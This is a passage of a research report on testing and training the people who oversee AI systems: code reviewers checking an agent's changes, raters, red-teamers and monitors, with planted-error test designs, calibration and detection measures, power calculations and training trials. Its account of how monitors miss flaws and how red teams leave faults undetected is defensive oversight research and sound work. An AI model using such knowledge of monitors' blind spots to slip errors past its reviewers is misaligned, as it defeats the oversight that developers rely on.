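Practising an oversight method prepares people differently from general experience with AI tools. Bowman and colleagues' participants worked with one model on one kind of question and were shown the right answer to every question. They learned to trust the model on facts and to doubt its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. General experience usually covers more models and more kinds of failure, but often without that feedback. An experiment could separate the effects of the two by recruiting people with different amounts of AI experience and giving only some of them feedback.

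Passing on other people's experience doesn't seem to be enough. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants the tips that people in Bowman and colleagues' study had found useful, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether the chatbot contradicts itself. Participants still did worse than the chatbot alone. Since everyone received the tips, the study can't show whether the tips helped a little.

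Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that showing participants the answers removes one of the hardest parts of an overseer's job, which is recognising when a method has become reliable enough to use. Developers could still train overseers on questions with known answers, but what the overseers learn might not carry over to questions without known answers.

### What these experiments recorded about their judges

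None of the experiments by Bowman, Michael, Recchia, Carro, Shi and their colleagues varied judges' familiarity with AI or compared judges by it in the main analyses. Recchia and colleagues came closest to collecting suitable data. The questionnaire in their second study covered education, English, and experience in medicine, law and artificial languages, but not AI.

Shi and colleagues recruited from a pool of "AI taskers" on Prolific, a site for finding research participants. These raters may have had more experience with AI work than the general public, but the study had no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell whether that experience affected their confidence.

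Some evidence may still be recoverable from the existing data:

- **Domain skill.** In Recchia and colleagues' second study, neither medical nor legal experience predicted how much probability people gave the right answers. But the analysis averaged over all four subjects, so an advantage for doctors on surgery questions could have disappeared among the questions on law and Lojban. A reanalysis could compare people on their own subject. The 48 probabilities from each person would also allow a rough individual AUC.
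- **AI knowledge.** Six of the 19 participants in Michael and colleagues' experiment belonged to the research team, and 12 were student debaters. Comparing the two groups' calibration would be a crude test of whether AI researchers judge themselves better. The researchers also knew the purpose of the experiment, and only three of them had experience of competitive debate, so a difference would be hard to interpret.
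- **Practice.** The order of the sessions in the older experiments could show whether judges' confidence moved closer to their accuracy as they received feedback.

Researchers could also contact former participants and ask how much they knew about AI at the time. But people are unlikely to remember accurately what they knew in 2023, and a test taken now would also measure what they have learned since. The delay would matter less for Shi and colleagues' raters, who took part this year. Shi and colleagues stored the raters' Prolific identifiers with the ratings, but they gave the raters no privacy notice and no formal consent procedure, so they would need to settle whether they may use the identifiers to contact them.

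## How to measure whether overseers know when they are wrong

A study of AI familiarity and oversight needs to record how often people's verdicts are right and how confident they were, and to measure what the same people know about AI without relying on self-reports. The scalable oversight experiments collected the first kind of data, and the law-school experiments collected a weak version of the second. Collecting both is feasible, but several obvious ways of analysing the results are misleading.

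### Building the test set

Suppose a company wants to test the people who review an agent's code. It takes 120 changes to a program, plants an error in 40 of them and makes sure the other 80 are sound. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones and include omissions as well as things done wrong, because one kind may be harder to find than the other. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge of teaching videos. They caught 51% of the planted false positives, where the judge reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something that was.

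The sound items need as much care as the flawed ones. If a "sound" change contains a real bug, the reviewer who finds it will be wrongly marked as raising a false alarm. Agreement among AI models is not enough to establish that an item is sound. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into policy topics, using eight different set-ups. For 191 questions, all eight chose the same topic and human coders had chosen another. Some of the human labels may be wrong, and different models would probably agree less than eight set-ups of one model.

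Dropping disputed items is no better. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed. A company that drops every change its experts disagree about will overstate its reviewers' accuracy in the same way. It should have the experts resolve the disagreement and keep the item.

If reviewers describe the errors in their own words, somebody has to decide whether each description matches the planted error. An AI model can do this, but the company should test it on both right and wrong descriptions. One AI scorer in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, rejected all 24 false reports of defects, so a test with only false reports would have given it a perfect score. But it confirmed none of six genuine reports, because it gave no verdict on them.

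### Collecting verdicts and probabilities

For each change, the reviewer says whether it is sound and how likely her verdict is to be right, from 50% to 100%. A percentage is better than a rating out of 5 because researchers can compare it with how often she is right and measure how overconfident she is.

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, show how to collect probability estimates carefully. Their participants used a slider with no starting position, to avoid suggesting an answer, and could win a $5 bonus under a rule that rewards honesty. In the usual version of this rule, the chance of winning is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Someone who is 70% sure wins 79% of the time if she says so, but only 70% of the time if she claims to be certain. Participants didn't have to follow the arithmetic,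 because they read in the instructions that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning.

The company should also record what reviewers do about their doubts. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors overall and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. But they often noticed a problem and left their rating as it was. They revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's output contained a planted error, compared with 17% where it was correct.

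At the end, the reviewer also estimates how many out of every ten flawed changes she caught. This estimate of her own detection rate is the belief that matters when a red-teamer decides to stop testing.

### Scoring each ability separately

Suppose a reviewer flags 24 of the 40 flawed changes and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Her detection rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate is 10%. She is right about 96 of the 120 changes, or 80%. If her average confidence was 88%, she overestimates her accuracy by 8 points. If she thinks she caught 80% of the flaws, she overestimates her detection rate by 20 points, which is a larger and more worrying error. The assessment also includes her AUC and Brier score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise recommends measuring calibration, discrimination and Brier score separately for AI agents.

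Researchers use the AUC to measure two skills that are easy to confuse. One use tests whether a person rates sound items as more likely to be sound than she rates flawed items, which shows how well she judges the work. The other tests whether she is more confident in her right verdicts than in her wrong ones, which shows how well she knows her own reliability. So far "discrimination" has meant the second skill, which is the one we need to measure to answer the question about AI familiarity.

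Discrimination is also the hardest of these abilities to measure. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures using data from six large sets of experiments, mostly on simple perceptual judgements. He recommends at least 100 judgements per person. With very few, it may be impossible to calculate a person's AUC, which requires at least one right and one wrong answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no significant difference in AUC between people who had used AI assistance and people who hadn't. But its test had only six questions, and the analysis excluded 303 of the 704 participants because they had got everything right or everything wrong.

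Rahnev also found that the AUC rises steeply as a task gets easier. Good programmers will therefore tend to have a higher AUC than beginners on the same code, even if they are no better at recognizing their own mistakes. Dividing each person's AUC by the value expected from their accuracy removes most of this effect, though it overcorrects a little. Choosing items for each person so that everyone finds the task about equally hard would avoid the problem, but it requires a larger pool of items.

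### Measuring familiarity and fitting the model

Measuring AI knowledge requires a test with right answers, since the Taiwanese teachers' ratings of their own knowledge matched their test scores so poorly. Logs are a better measure of tool experience than memory, since one developer in METR's trial misreported their hours at first. The logs should show what people used AI for as well as how long they used it. The company should test domain skill beforehand, without AI and on different items, for example by having people find bugs in human-written code.

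A statistical model can then use every verdict instead of one average per person. A suitable one is:

log-odds that a verdict is right = *a* + *b*·*c* + *g*·*K* + *d*·*K*·*c* + reviewer effect + item effect

*c* is the reviewer's confidence in that verdict, also converted to log-odds, and *K* is her AI knowledge relative to the average. Claims of 100% have infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to cap them, for example at 99%. If *g* is negative, people with more AI knowledge are right less often than others who state the same confidence, so they are more overconfident. If *d* is positive, the confidence of people with more AI knowledge is a better guide to which of their verdicts are right. The model also includes the same pair of terms for tool experience and for domain skill, to separate their effects from those of AI knowledge.

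The reviewer effect accounts for the similarity among one person's verdicts, and the item effect accounts for some errors being much harder to find than others. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the silent defects, depending on the task. An analysis that ignores grouping by reviewer and item treats the data as more informative than they are. According to its full title, *We Fixed the Scorer First* lost its planted-defect result after correcting for this grouping.

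### Subtracting a score from an estimate

Many studies compute overestimation as a person's estimated score minus their actual score. By this measure, people with low scores nearly always overestimate most. Much of this pattern is arithmetic, because a lower actual score makes the difference larger for any given estimate.

The law-school study is a good example. An earlier version of it, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), reports a correlation of −.43 between overestimation and actual score. If *E* is the estimate, *P* the score, *s* a standard deviation and *r* the correlation between *E* and *P*, then:

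correlation of (*E* − *P*) with *P* = (*r*·*s*<sub>E</sub> − *s*<sub>P</sub>) / √(*s*<sub>E</sub>² + *s*<sub>P</sub>² − 2*r*·*s*<sub>E</sub>·*s*<sub>P</sub>)

The published values are *r* = .32, *s*<sub>E</sub> = 3.72 and *s*<sub>P</sub> = 2.88. The formula gives −.43 from these three values, so this correlation adds no information to them. If participants had chosen their estimates at random (*r* = 0), it would have been −.61. It would have been zero only if *r* were .77, when each extra problem solved goes with an estimate exactly one problem higher.

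Luck makes this worse. The standard deviation from chance alone is about two problems, so someone who would average 13 out of 20 over many such tests will often score 11 or 15 on a given day. If she estimates 13 each time, she looks overconfident when she scores 11 and underconfident when she scores 15, although her self-knowledge is the same. This is regression to the mean. A simple remedy is to split the test, sort people by their score on one half, and compute their overestimation on the other.

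Comparing people who got the same score doesn't fully solve the problem either. If people who know AI well really are better at the task, then those of them who scored 13 will more often be strong performers who did worse than usual. They will tend to give higher estimates, for good reason, but will be classified as overconfident. Caplin and colleagues handled a similar problem by measuring each skill twice and using one measurement to correct for the noise in the other.

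### When 99 items in 100 are sound

Averages can also hide a complete failure to find flaws. A monitor might approve all 1,000 items in a set where ten (1%) are flawed, saying each time that she is 99% sure. Her colleague reads the same items and holds back 36, including six of the ten flawed ones. He estimates a 17% chance of a flaw for each item he holds back and a 0.4% chance for each of the others, and both estimates match the actual rates.

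| | Approves everything | Holds back 36 items |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items caught | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Sound items held back | 0 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Correct decisions | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| Average stated chance of a flaw minus actual share | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0090 |
| AUC for telling flawed items from sound ones | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The monitor who does nothing has higher accuracy than the other monitor. Both are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier scores differ by less than 0.001. Only the detection rate and the AUC show that the monitor who does nothing is useless.

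Anyone looks overconfident if a tester picks out only the cases they got wrong, so it is unfair to judge her by the ten flawed items alone, even though she was 99% sure of each and wrong every time. Her 99% is accurate as a statement about the agent. If she is mistaken, it is about her own checking, and asking how many flaws she catches in every ten can reveal that. An answer of "eight" is 80 points too high, while "none, I just approve them" shows excellent self-knowledge.

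Planting errors in a third of the items solves the problem of too few flaws, but some results then don't carry over to ordinary work. In the test of 120 changes, the reviewer flagged 32, of which 24 (75%) were flawed. If only 1% of changes were flawed and her detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, she would flag 60 flawed and 990 sound changes out of every 10,000, so only about 6% of her flags would be right.

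Her detection rate would probably fall too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from experiments in which people searched pictures for a target, such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and in some experiments the miss rate rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled as the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

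Caruso and colleagues found no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from other things, but a very large shift (1.8 standard deviations) in how much evidence they required before reporting one. Small studies with dramatic results may have inflated that estimate. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. If code review works similarly, a test with many errors could rank reviewers fairly well but would overstate how many flaws each of them catches at work. This needs testing, because reading code is quite different from scanning a picture.

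### Reviewers who know about the planted errors

Planting errors in a test changes the performance it is meant to measure. People who know that a test contains planted errors look for them, as one participant in the coding-agent experiment said after an unexpected failure. Planting errors can also make people better at finding the errors nobody planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched 250 displays for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of them. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the T in the original displays. Further experiments in the paper suggest that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that the benefit was mostly limited to targets resembling the extra ones.

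Airports partly avoid this by testing people during their normal work. Their software projects pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, and screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test. A company could similarly add flawed changes to its review queue, provided that it told staff about the practice in general terms and removed every planted error before release. This method is slow. If a reviewer handles 50 changes a week and 2% contain a planted error, she sees one planted error a week, so showing her 40 would take most of a year.

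A sensible compromise is to measure discrimination with a test that contains many planted errors, and detection with an unannounced test that contains few. Researchers can also tell a random half of the reviewers about the planted errors to measure how knowing about them affects the results. This matters because AI experts may be more likely than others to guess that errors were planted, which would make them look more careful than they are at work.

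### How many people and how many errors

In the law-school experiments, the correlation (*r*) between self-rated technical understanding of AI and overestimation was about .20. A study needs about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size at the usual 5% threshold. The calculation converts *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) in a sample of *n* people. For *r* = .20, *z* is 0.203. This has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance), so *n* is (2.80 / 0.203)² + 3.

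The coding-agent experiment found no detectable link between agent experience and fixing defects, but it had only 36 participants. With a sample that small, a correlation near zero has a 95% interval of roughly −.33 to .33, so the result can't rule out a link as large as the one in the law-school study. An experiment of that size would detect a true correlation of .20 only about one time in five.

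Studies need more people when their measures are noisy. Rahnev split people's judgements in two and checked whether both parts gave similar estimates of a person's discrimination. The average agreement was .42 with 50 judgements and .86 with 100. The figure for 100 may be optimistic, since doubling the length of a test with a reliability of .42 normally raises its reliability to only about .60. People's scores also varied a lot from one day to the next, even with 400 judgements.

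| Aim, with 80% power | Needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a correlation of .20 with perfect measures | 194 people |
| The same for discrimination, 100 judgements each | 226 people (about 330 if the reliability is .60) |
| The same for discrimination, 50 judgements each | 465 people |
| Tell 40% detection from 55%, unrelated verdicts | 173 verdicts on flawed items per group |
| The same with ten flawed items per reviewer | about 49 reviewers per group |

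The last row assumes that two verdicts by the same person correlate at .2. Ten verdicts from one reviewer are then less informative than ten from different people, so if each reviewer gives ten, the company needs 1 + 9 × .2, or 2.8, times as many verdicts. It also needs many different errors, because five hundred verdicts on the same ten bugs would reveal little about how reviewers judge other bugs.

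Average confidence is much easier to measure. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, 120 volunteers played a 40-question perceptual game 15 times over eight weeks, and their average confidence was very stable (.86). A short test can therefore measure how confident someone tends to be, but a long one is needed to measure whether they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

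### Calibration and the benefit of AI advice

Caplin and colleagues' experiment has most of the features described above. Their 732 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21. A randomly chosen 493 of them saw an AI model's estimate alongside half of the photographs, and the rest saw no estimates. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of the participants were without its help.

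People working alone were right about 65% of the time, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 11 points on average. AI advice raised accuracy by 6.9 points. Among people with the same unaided accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more from the advice. Less confident participants did worse mostly when the AI was wrong, presumably because they deferred to it, and more confident ones did worse when it was right. Even with the advice, 68% did worse than if they had copied the AI every time.

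The researchers measured skill on photographs without advice and the benefit from advice on other photographs, so a lucky run couldn't affect both. Among people who never saw advice, calibration was unrelated to accuracy on the second set, which makes it less likely that calibration merely reflected skill. However, the researchers couldn't assign calibration at random, so another trait, such as patience, may explain why calibrated people used the advice better. Their main measure is also only the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't capture discrimination. The analysis doesn't include AI knowledge, and adding a short test of it to this design would be an inexpensive way to study this report's question with an adequate sample.

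### Correcting confidence through the model's wording

Another approach is to change what overseers see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans a language model's explanations and asked how likely its answers were to be right. People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60). The models' internal probabilities for their own answers did much better (0.75 to 0.78). Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right from wrong. The participants' AUC measures how well they judged the model's answers, so it doesn't show how well they knew their own reliability.

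The researchers then had the models write explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's calibration and AUC both improved. This result came from filtering the data rather than from a live trial, and in the multiple-choice experiments people's final answers didn't become more accurate.

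Such wording could help a reviewer decide where to look, even if she is unfamiliar with AI. But it reflects the model's own confidence, so a reviewer who trusts it will be confidently wrong wherever the model is.

### Scoring reviewers from their records

Companies would like to judge reviewers from the records they already have instead of running the test. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, tried this with 541,621 checks by 483 bookkeepers, who confirmed or corrected an AI system's labels for financial transactions. They counted a correction as right if no other reviewer later overturned it. They also scored each reviewer's behaviour on each client's books, giving higher scores for moderate speed, consistency and rarely changing one's mind.

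Among reviewers who rarely revised their work, those whose corrections mostly failed had a better average behaviour score (76) than those whose corrections mostly survived (70). Experts and people who aren't thinking can evidently both act decisively, so records of behaviour are of little use without some measure of who was right.

Sinha and Pandey call the weaker group "overconfident", but nobody asked these reviewers how confident they were. They also sorted people into the two groups by how many of their corrections survived, so the gap in survival between the groups (5% against 99%) is partly a result of the sorting. The label may also rest on very little evidence. About 99% of all corrections survived, so the 577 reviewer–client pairs in the weaker group could have had only about four failed corrections each, on average.

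Their result on experience deserves similar caution. Corrections survived between 98.5% and 99.4% of the time whether a reviewer had worked with a client for a week or for more than four months. The researchers conclude that calibration is a stable trait and not something people learn on the job, but survival was so close to 100% that experience could hardly have improved it. The measure also leaves out errors that reviewers approve, because an approval leaves no correction to overturn, though planted errors would reveal them.

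### An experiment that assigns familiarity at random

Even a perfect version of the reviewers' test would show only that AI familiarity and self-assessment are correlated. To find out whether familiarity changes self-assessment, researchers have to randomly choose who becomes familiar with AI.

Researchers could recruit people who have the skills for a task but have used AI little, and test them on half of the items as a baseline. They would then randomly assign people to four groups for eight weeks. One group would use an AI agent in its daily work, one would take a course on how AI systems work and fail, one would do both, and one would do neither. The two groups without the AI course would take an equally long course on something unrelated, so that extra attention couldn't explain the results. At the end, everyone would check the remaining items, give a verdict and a probability for each,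 and estimate how many flaws they had caught.

The most important outcome would be how much people's estimated detection rate changes compared with their actual rate. Some of the final items should come from a model that participants haven't used, because one frequent chatbot user who was good at recognising AI prose lost most of that skill when the prose came from a new model.

Detecting an effect equivalent to a correlation of .20 would take about 194 people in total, and the same people can be used to compare AI use with no use and the course with no course. If some people ignore their assignment, so that the difference in actual exposure between the groups is only 70% of what the researchers intended, the study would need about 400 people. Finding out whether the course changes the effect of using AI would take about four times as many people as finding a main effect of the same size.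 Eight weeks may also have a much smaller effect than years of use, in which case even these numbers are too low.

The hardest part of such a study may be finding people willing to work without AI. METR's second experiment had problems because developers refused to, so bookkeepers or trainees would probably be easier to study than professional programmers.

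## Choosing and training raters, red-teamers and monitors

Trials of AI training have mostly measured whether people still accept wrong advice afterwards. They seldom show whether people know how often they accept it, so there is less evidence about how training affects self-assessment than about how it affects checking.

### Physicians with twenty hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wanted to. Half of the physicians got sound recommendations, while the other half got recommendations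 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed group's advice contained errors in only half of its cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

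The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. Because every physician had taken the course, we can't tell whether it reduced the harm. In three cases, the flawed group received misleading advice while the other group received good advice. Without a group that worked alone, we also can't tell how much of the 14-point difference came from the misleading advice and how much from missing the good advice.

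A better trial would have four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or flawed advice. Physicians would also give a probability with each diagnosis, because one who follows bad advice but reports 50% confidence at least gives her colleagues a reason to recheck the diagnosis.

### A short text and a two-hour workshop

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT, as a control, or a longer text. The longer text also explained how the model predicts text, where it goes wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. Students spent about four minutes reading it. All the students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a ChatGPT recommendation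 that they could accept or reject. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Working in small groups, the pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, evaluated the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

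The two experiments measured different things, but both recorded how often students accepted something good and something bad.

| | Accepted when good | Accepted when bad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers: introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| ChatGPT's answers: longer text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |
| Suggested prompts: no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 points |
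| Suggested prompts: workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 points |

The text seems to have made students more suspicious of everything, including right answers, while the workshop seems to have made pupils more selective. But neither study establishes statistically that selectivity changed. The Estonian sample is especially small, and its results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in the acceptance of wrong answers to a 13-point rise.

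Rejecting ChatGPT's wrong answers also helped these students little. In the 69 cases where they did so, they then chose from four options, one of which was right, and picked it 22 times (32%). Guessing would give 25%. Suspicion can stop an overseer from approving bad work, but the overseer needs skill in the task to know what is wrong with it.

Among pupils who had accepted a poor prompt, 59% of those who had attended the workshop asked the chatbot follow-up questions, compared with 28% of the others. Their final answers were also slightly better (11.4 against 10.3 out of 20). But which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended missed the test, so the groups may have differed for other reasons.

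Neither experiment gives an employer much reason to trust what staff say about a course. The workshop was useful, but the pupils' questionnaire answers about AI hardly changed after it, and across all pupils those answers were unrelated to performance (a correlation of .01). The Estonian students who read the longer text said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they made no better use of its answers.

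Other short lessons have worked. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made people less likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice. They also cite one by Chiang and Yin in which a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data reduced over-reliance. General calls for distrust look less promising than this kind of warning about when to be suspicious. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* summarises two image-classification experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which urging people to be sceptical of an AI's advice tended to make their performance worse.

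### Meeting failures during training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared telling people that a machine can fail with letting them see it fail. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the help of an automated aid, which raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. During practice, half of them also experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm.

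In the main session, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in practice. Only 23 people took part, but the difference is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well. The warning-only group had apparently learned from one failure what the others had learned in training, but in a real spacecraft that failure could do serious damage.

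The training made almost no difference to how students handled a different kind of failure, a false diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end, 74% of the students followed it. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory had the reverse result. Students who had met false diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look for problems more often while the aid was silent.

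If this applies to language models, a reviewer trained on examples of invented references will check references but may be no more likely to notice that an agent has left out a safety check. Trainers would need to include examples of each important kind of failure and update them when a new model fails differently. Even with this training, reviewers can look at the right information and still miss an error. About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had first opened all the information they needed to reject it.

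### Training confidence

Some experiments have tried to make people's confidence more accurate directly. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* describes an early one, in which people answered 35 two-option general-knowledge questions and half the participants were told how they had done on the first five. People got only about half of those five right, so the feedback mostly showed them their mistakes, and it made them less overconfident on the other 30 questions.

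Feedback helped doctors less. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 residents, about half of whom received feedback, diagnosed 12 cases. Feedback had no detectable effect on calibration overall. It lowered average confidence in correct diagnoses from 6.5 to 5.9 but in wrong ones only from 5.3 to 5.1, so if anything, the residents' confidence became a worse guide to which diagnoses needed a second opinion.

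The effect of feedback may depend on its content. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, two groups practised a visual task over eight sessions. One group received feedback on how well it did the task, and the other on how well its confidence matched its performance. Both did about equally well at the task, but only the second group's confidence became more closely related to its accuracy. The improvement carried over to a memory test that the group had not practised. This is encouraging, although the simple visual task had clear right answers, which code review often lacks.

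The most recent experiment, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), shows how people can become better calibrated without learning what to doubt. In it, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in pictures were "blasts", immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 pictures and saw the right answer after each, then judged 100 more and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged new pictures with no help.

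Everyone saw output from the same AI, which was 94% accurate, but in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw probabilities the researchers had corrected to match its accuracy, and the third saw only its verdicts.

Only the group with the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. At the start, when its members gave a probability of 90%, the true chance was about two in three, according to the researchers' fitted curve. By the end, it was about 77%. The other groups also saw 100 right answers but stayed as overconfident as before. The members of the improved group had simply become less extreme across the board. They were no better than the others at separating blasts from other cells, and they showed no sign of having learned which cells deserved more doubt.

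An overseer who learns this way would probably need to learn again when her work becomes easier or harder. The method also shows people probabilities that understate the model's reliability, and the researchers say their result doesn't justify doing so covertly. They asked participants about their everyday use of AI but did not analyse the answers. Those answers could show whether heavy users started out more overconfident, or learned less.

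### Hiring raters

Rating has become a large business. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that AI companies' suppliers contract with lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade models' answers. Handshake, a supplier that began as a job site for graduates, now takes in nearly $1 billion a year from this work, before paying its contractors. Another supplier, Mercor, trains models to predict how well a person will do a job and uses them to recruit experts.

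Suppliers also check raters once they are working. According to Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge*, Surge uses about 50,000 expert contractors and lets customers specify narrow rater profiles. Surge then monitors how often those raters are right on items with known answers and how often they agree with one another. Accuracy is the more useful measure, because raters who share a misconception will agree on the wrong answer.

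Research projects publish more detail about their screening, and they differ in whether they ask for credentials or test performance:

- For *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce research on language models, the researchers chose 30 specialists by their doctorates, publications and experience as reviewers.
- For *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), people who judged videos about research papers first had to answer seven of ten questions on the background to each paper.
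- For *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), crowd workers had to pass a test that resembled the rating task. Between 5% and 10% of their later questions were hidden checks with known answers, and the researchers rejected work that failed them.
- For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), supervisors compared candidates' ratings with reference answers. Where the two differed, a supervisor read the candidate's comments before deciding how serious the difference was.

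The last arrangement has an advantage over automatic scoring because reference answers are sometimes wrong, and a candidate who notices an error will lose marks unless somebody reads her reasons. Credentials make sense where nobody has reliable answers to test against, but a publication record in AI is weak evidence of how carefully someone reads the fortieth answer of the day.

A rough calculation shows how much it could matter how a company screens applicants. Suppose applicants catch 60% of flawed answers on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the company hires the top tenth on some measure. Suppose also that self-rated AI skill correlates with the ability to catch flaws at .24, the highest correlation Zhang and colleagues found between teachers' self-rated and tested AI knowledge. That is generous, since catching flaws is a different skill from knowing about AI. A team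 hired on self-ratings would then catch about 66% of flawed answers. A test with ten seeded errors would correlate with true ability at about .7, and a team hired on it would catch about 79%. With 40 seeded errors, the team would catch about 84%.

The test also needs sound answers and a stated probability for each verdict, as in the code-review test described earlier.

Testing also matters for candidates with domain skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were right, the least experienced group got 80% of the ratings right and the most experienced 82%. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and even the most experienced got only 46%. A screening test in which the AI was always right would have made the groups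 look almost the same, so tests should include AI advice that is sometimes wrong.

### When red-teamers find nothing

AI knowledge probably helps red-teamers most at the start, when they decide where to look. Someone who understands how developers train a model can guess which situations the training missed. This knowledge probably helps less with judging the model's answers. A red-teamer who knows no biology may count an alarming but false answer as a success and overlook an accurate one that sounds unremarkable. She can therefore overestimate or underestimate her own success.

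Generalists can review cases first and send the difficult ones to specialists. Scale, a data-labelling company, did this with experts in fields such as medicine, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, according to Sacra. This can fail if a generalist doesn't recognise that a case is difficult, so specialists could also review a random sample of the conversations in which generalists found nothing.

When a red team finds no problems, the result is hard to interpret. If 300 independent attempts, chosen at random from ordinary use, produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%. (At a rate of 1%, 300 clean attempts in a row would happen about 5% of the time.) A service with a million conversations a day could still have thousands of failures daily. The calculation doesn't strictly apply to red-teamers, because they concentrate on what they think is risky instead of sampling ordinary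 use at random. Whether this works better than random sampling depends on whether they think of the right risks.

Seeded failures can show how well a red team finds faults. Suppose a company trains ten known faults into a test version of a model and the red team finds nine. With only ten faults, the team's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. In the earlier example, where the red-teamer found nothing, the remaining risk would be about 2% at a detection rate of 90% and about 10% at 55%. Making seeded faults resemble real ones is also hardest for failures that nobody has imagined yet.

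Two teams that work separately can estimate how many faults both have missed, without any seeded faults. Ecologists use much the same method to count fish in a lake. Say one team finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four.

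The estimate of how many faults remain assumes that one team's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. Two teams of AI specialists with the same training and favourite ideas will find more of the same faults than this assumes, so the estimate will be too low. This is a practical reason to choose teams with different backgrounds. If both teams find nothing, the method gives no estimate, and the company must again rely on seeded faults and the teams' own opinions.

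### Monitors and second reviews

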